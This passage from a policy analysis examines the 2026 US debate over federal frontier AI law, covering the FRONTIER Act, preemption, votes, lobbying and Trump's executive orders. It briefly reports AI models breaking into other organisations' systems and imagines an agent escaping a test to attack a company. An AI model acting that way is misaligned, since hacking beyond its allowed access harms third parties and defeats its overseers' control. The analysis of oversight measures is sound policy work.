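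Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who took part in the same debate, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. His position suggests a possible compromise, but section 9(b) would have displaced the core of his own frontier bill, which required safety plans and incident reports.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote showed little support for overriding the states without offering anything in return. It is weaker evidence of whether senators would override some state laws in exchange for federal audits and emergency powers.

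### Committees and the House floor

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft also dealt with matters such as research funding, schools and job training, so it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up to avoid this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was not among them. The bills that cleared committee contained the less disputed parts of the package, without the safety duties or the preemption clause.

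The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, 2026). Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. Each committee can hold a bill back or rewrite the parts it oversees, and its chair gains influence over the AI industry by keeping jurisdiction over AI.

A single AI committee would reduce the number of committees a bill must pass through. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported one.

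The House majority's leaders decide which bills get a vote. On 16 September Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, more than twice as many as the request had. Obernolte, who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. He was well placed to get a vote because he belonged to the leadership, but he still called the process "frustratingly slow".

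The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and start over in committee. Jeffries's control of the schedule should remove the obstacle that Liccardo's group faced, but it will not determine which committee writes the law.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Opponents of state AI laws raised large sums early. By late 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future had collected more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future spent some of its money against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. An affiliated group announced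 a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal AI law that would preempt state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stricter oversight, and by late 2025 was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

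These sums give a legislator in a close race a reason to avoid the subject, since the campaign against Bores showed other sponsors what they might face. They do not show that money changed anyone's vote. Deadlock in Congress also hurts the donors, because it leaves in place the state laws they want to remove. A company that opposes every rule gains more from deadlock than one that wants a weak national standard.

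### Who should review a model

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer sees the choice between mandatory and voluntary safeguards as a central disagreement in AI policymaking. The administration has chosen voluntary testing, and its June executive order rules out using the new framework to license models. Among those who want mandatory checks, Gottheimer favours a government agency, while Obernolte and Trahan would rely on government-licensed private organisations.

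Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about biological and nuclear weapons, where the most useful tests may involve classified information. But the agency would have to compete with developers for experts, as the states do. Private verifiers could pay experts more and examine a developer continuously, though that developer would be their customer.

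The newsletter amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could limit which developers can compete. As summarised, however, the FRONTIER Act does not make a model's release depend on a verifier's approval, and only developers with revenue above $5 billion need a verifier. A shortage would probably raise those developers' costs before it delayed any releases. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the market for verifiers and on their independence.

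### The election and the votes a bill needs

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. On 1 December Lau and colleagues put the seat counts at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with three House seats unassigned. The 56 Senate seats include independents such as Sanders who sit with the Democrats.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

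| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill with support in both parties could win over four Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about a sixth of the House's. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, so it has attracted far fewer House Republicans so far than an override would need.

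Democrats may also split. The leaders of their AI commission rejected the draft that Trahan co-wrote, and members who want Sanders's ban may not accept a bill that lets development continue. If five Democratic senators opposed a bill, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto.

Congress could get around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill the president wants, such as the annual defence bill. Congress overrode President Trump's veto of that bill by large margins in the winter of 2020–21, the only override of his first term. But Republicans had strong reasons to protect military pay and programmes, and they may be less willing to override a veto for the sake of AI audits.

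Public opinion gives both parties a reason to act. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey early in 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, Hendrix reports. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

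The evidence from election day is harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two issues, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and local building projects, since voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. None of these results shows how people would choose between a state law and a weaker national one.

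### Where the parties agree

In late 2026, the broadest agreement was on limiting chip exports, which House leaders of both parties supported adding to the defence bill. On frontier models, Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft provide for all three, as well as incident reports to the Commerce Department and a 72-hour deadline for outside evaluators to report an imminent danger.

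Some Republicans would go further. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let victims of AI hacking sue the developers and operators of the agents responsible. In November, House members of both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after an incident. It had more than two dozen members by the start of December.

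Lawmakers agree less about stopping a model than about disclosure and audits. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after certain catastrophes. Obernolte accepts an emergency order from the Commerce Department, and Lawler accepts a review before release. A bill on disclosure and audits alone would therefore be easier to pass, but it would leave out the power to stop a model, which is the power an industry body most clearly lacks.

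### What a federal law could strengthen or weaken

The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws in several ways. Officials could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not comply by writing a vague one. According to the bill's summary, loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, which would make it easier to classify the Hugging Face attack as one. The bill's spending test would also cover a heavily funded developer with modest sales, but not a laboratory with no revenue.

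Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The developer in the earlier example gained $100 million by skipping a test and had a 25% chance of being caught. If the breach counted as one violation lasting 60 days, the maximum fine would be $60 million and the expected cost $15 million. That is 60 times the expected cost of a first state fine, but still too little to deter the developer. The violation would have to last 400 days for the expected cost to match the gain.

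In return, states would lose the power to write new rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers. New York's new AI office might have little left to regulate, and Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audit began. States could still sue under general law, so California's consumer and nuisance claims against OpenAI should survive. The June draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the summary of the July bill doesn't mention them. Another bill from the divided package may include that protection.

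Preemption would do the most harm if the federal government neglected its own law. An under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and license the verifiers, and an administration that disliked the law could fill the post with someone who did little. State attorneys general who opted in could still seek fines for missing frameworks and audits, but they could not issue an emergency order or fill gaps in the federal rules with their own.

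The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Under the July version, a state that tried to act first could face a preemption challenge.

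## How the White House's dismissal of risk warnings affects binding rules

A federal AI bill needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he rejects many of the warnings that led lawmakers to write such bills. He also directs the agencies that enforce existing law and would enforce a new one. But he can't repeal a state law or create a national standard by himself.

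### What Trump and senior officials have said

In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump accused Congress of trying to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. He went further in September, after Dario Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also called the push for regulation "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

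On 14 September Trump declared, "I am the Hoax Buster", and compared fears that AI would destroy the world to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference where he called such predictions irresponsible, The Straits Times reports. Trump repeated the word "hoax" at the UN General Assembly later that month, Fladgate reports. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He has instead encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, AP reports.

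Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Vice President JD Vance has also rejected calls for tighter controls. House Speaker Mike Johnson interpreted Trump's posts more mildly, telling reporters that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years.

On Johnson's reading, someone could dismiss predictions of extinction and still support rules against AI hacking. The administration's documents fit that reading better than Trump's posts do. His June executive order acknowledges that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" and directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences.

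### The administration's case

Trump mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China and would lose its lead by restricting its own companies. He also expects AI and data centres to drive more growth than oil or the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports his complaint that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

These are reasonable objections to a long pause that only American developers observe. They are weaker against a duty to publish a safety framework or accept an audit, which need not delay a model. Competition with China can also be a reason for clear rules. In August five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent safety testing, arguing that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" made Chinese models look more predictable to customers. The June freeze on Anthropic's models was a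 recent example of such a restriction.

The administration also distrusts the companies asking for rules. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has the more familiar worry that the leading developers want rules that would keep competitors out. Ferguson's suspicion is the stronger one, and the two are hard to reconcile, because a company that expects a rule to protect it from competition does not expect the rule to ruin it. Trump's critics question his motives too. The New Republic, which opposes him, reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet.

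Finally, Trump argues that no new law is necessary because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports. The June freeze and the FTC's subpoenas are some evidence for this.

Criminal law is less useful against accidents, because the main federal anti-hacking statute generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. It covers a criminal who directs an AI agent to break into a bank, but not a developer whose agent escapes from a test and attacks another company. No federal law requires that developer to have its safeguards checked beforehand.

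### What the president can do alone

| Measure | What the president can do alone | What needs Congress or a court |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse to sign a bill | Congress can override him |
| Agency priorities | Choose which cases and risks get attention | Congress sets budgets and grants new powers |
| December 2025 order | Create a legal team and list state laws to challenge | A court must block a state law, or Congress must displace it |
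| March 2026 framework | Recommend a national law | Congress must pass it |
| June 2026 order | Offer to test models by agreement | Congress would have to create a general licence |

Trump does not appear to have threatened to veto any particular AI bill. Republicans control both chambers, so he hasn't needed to, because their leaders can keep a bill from reaching him. House Speaker Mike Johnson has largely deferred to the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on the day the companies signed the White House accord, Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

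Other senior Republicans were more open to a bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a measure requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has supported "rules and guardrails" but called slowing AI down an "impossible endeavor". Trump's opposition makes it politically riskier for members like these to defy their party's leader, though its effect is hard to separate from that of disputes over preemption and committee jurisdiction.

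Trump's veto will matter more once Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. But he also wants to displace state AI laws across the country, which only a statute can reliably do. That gives him a reason to sign a bill that displaces them, even if it places some duties on developers. It is unclear how many duties he would accept.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws on 11 December 2025, a few months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on them. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of the most onerous state laws.

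When he signed the order, Trump said companies could not build AI if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). None of the state frontier laws requires approval of a model, but several sets of rules can still be expensive to follow.

The order does not cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*) that without action by Congress, the president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge such laws or punish states for passing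 them.

Weiser probably goes too far on lawsuits, because the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. The order suggests arguing, for example, that state AI laws regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law even though most of the pork it covered came from other states.

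The order also targets laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This could threaten the laws in California, New York and Illinois more seriously, because they depend on published frameworks. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. The frontier laws mostly ask a developer to describe its own safety procedures. A court may regard that as ordinary factual disclosure, but the question is unsettled.

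The first case concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law requiring developers to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit, arguing that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the court allowed the department to join. The equal protection argument would be of little use against a law on safety frameworks, which does not sort people by race or sex.

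Colorado repealed its law before any court had decided the constitutional question. Three days after the department stepped in, a magistrate judge suspended penalties until the court could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser had joined xAI and the department in asking for more time because the legislature might change the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July, though an administration proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump signed his order.

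As of June, the White House had shown no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox 32 Chicago. The administration did join xAI's suit against Colorado, so the report is accurate only if joining a suit does not count as taking a state to court. The administration does not appear to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois since then.

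The order's other measures depend on powers that Congress has granted. The order directs the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with onerous AI laws, but only as far as federal law allows. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The commission's deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so a late list delays this step too. The commission would also have to show that its authority over communications extends to AI models. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot displace state law unless Congress has given it that power.

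Congress could also stop the order. Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would forbid agencies to spend money carrying it out. Trump could veto that bill as well.

### The March 2026 framework

The December order also called for a proposal for a national law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, outlines one. According to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House hoped to advance legislation within a few months.

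The framework asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it describes as "inherently interstate". The ban would likely cover the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, so California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive. But they could not penalise a developer for another person's unlawful use of its model. A developer would therefore be better protected from state penalties if a criminal used its chatbot to plan an attack than if its own agent carried out the attack during a test.

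The framework would put little in place of the state frontier laws. It recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and can consult developers about the risks. But it proposes no safety frameworks, audits or incident reports, and no power to stop a release. It also recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body and rely instead on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". SAFA could supply such standards, but no agency would have a clear duty to check them.

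This leaves room for a compromise in Congress, though perhaps only a small one. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework, which also covers children's safety and electricity prices. He warned that doing so while satisfying their constituents may be difficult. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law would suit the White House, but its emergency orders and licensed verifiers go well beyond what the framework recommends.

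### The June 2026 order and agency priorities

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that before May, some officials had compared their plans for frontier models to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. The draft order that Trump shelved in May and the order he signed on 2 June both ruled out that approach.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

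The developer that cut short its biological test in the earlier example would not break any rule in the order, because the order's tests cover cyber capabilities and the developer could decline to take part. No one could sue to make the government test the model either, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Developers may still feel pressure to cooperate. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary but with "mandatory implications". The ban on licensing applies only to that section of the order and leaves other legal powers, including export controls, untouched. A company that remembers the June freeze has good reason to accept a voluntary test. But the public cannot tell from this pressure what a developer must do, and the government can apply it to one company and not another.

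A president can impose some binding duties on AI developers without a new law. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His choice of a voluntary system in June was therefore partly a policy decision, although a permanent licensing scheme would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

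In August officials discussed an unpublished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Mint. They also told developers that the voluntary tests would not apply to open-weight models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that keeping the framework private deepened "a serious gap in federal oversight".

CAISI's role is uncertain too. The June order gives the main decision to the NSA and does not mention CAISI, though it includes the Commerce Department's standards institute, where CAISI is based. The president can expand or reduce CAISI's work, but Congress sets its budget. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, for fiscal 2027, $77 million more than the year before. That money would help protect public systems from AI-enabled attacks, but it would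 not pay CAISI to examine the models.

Presidential opposition can also weaken a law after Congress passes it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. To make a frontier AI law work under a reluctant president, Congress can set deadlines that courts will enforce, or let state attorneys general sue, as the FRONTIER Act would. The FTC issued the subpoenas in its inquiry a month after Trump's posts, which is evidence that dismissive statements do not always stop enforcement.

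### Whether the accord prepares for a law or replaces one

Some of Trump's other actions are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". He brokered the White House accord, and his officials later set dates for the companies to carry it out. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks weaken the argument that any restraint must be one-sided, but a reporting channel does not limit what either country's developers may build.

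The accord could prepare for a law. Its signatories accept that Congress might one day codify its terms, and the minimum standards due in January could give lawmakers a text that the largest companies had already agreed to. A year of audits would also show which requirements are practical.

So far, though, the White House has treated the accord more as a substitute for legislation. The accord matches the March framework's preference for industry-led standards, and the administration has not proposed a bill that would make its terms binding. The companies' deadlines fall just as the new Congress begins work, so opponents of a bill could cite the new audits as proof that it is unnecessary. The 2023 White House pledges were also supposed to lead to legislation but did not, even though the president at the time said he wanted it.

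The White House would give better evidence that it is preparing for a law if it published which companies met the deadlines, or if it supported a bill that required audits while preempting state law. If it asked Congress for preemption alone, the accord would become the main national safeguard.

### Private standards and state laws

The three companies were already discussing a joint body when Trump dismissed the risks in his September posts, so the timing does not support the idea that those posts drove developers to write their own standards.

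The administration's earlier decisions probably affected SAFA's form. When the draft order stalled, the plan changed from a supervised body to a private one. Those decisions don't explain why developers wanted common standards, since the Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, when the White House favoured regulation.

States also began legislating before Trump's order. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024, and the California and New York legislatures had passed frontier bills by September 2025. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Fox 32 Chicago reports, and some sponsors were Republicans. This suggests the order failed to deter legislators, but not that it provoked them. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed Trump's threat by saying her state was "pretty independent".

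The best evidence of a direct effect comes from California. On 18 September, four days after the "Hoax Buster" post, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and work towards a "kill switch" for rogue models. He blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to act and asked Trump and Congress to adopt California's rules as a national floor. Newsom opposes Trump politically and had signed SB 53 a year earlier, so the posts may have affected his timing and language more than his policy.

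The lack of a federal law probably did more to prompt the state laws than anything Trump said about the risks. His opposition is one reason there is no federal law, but Congress did not pass a frontier AI law under Biden either. The state laws may now make a federal one more likely. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that the state laws had increased the pressure on Congress and that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.
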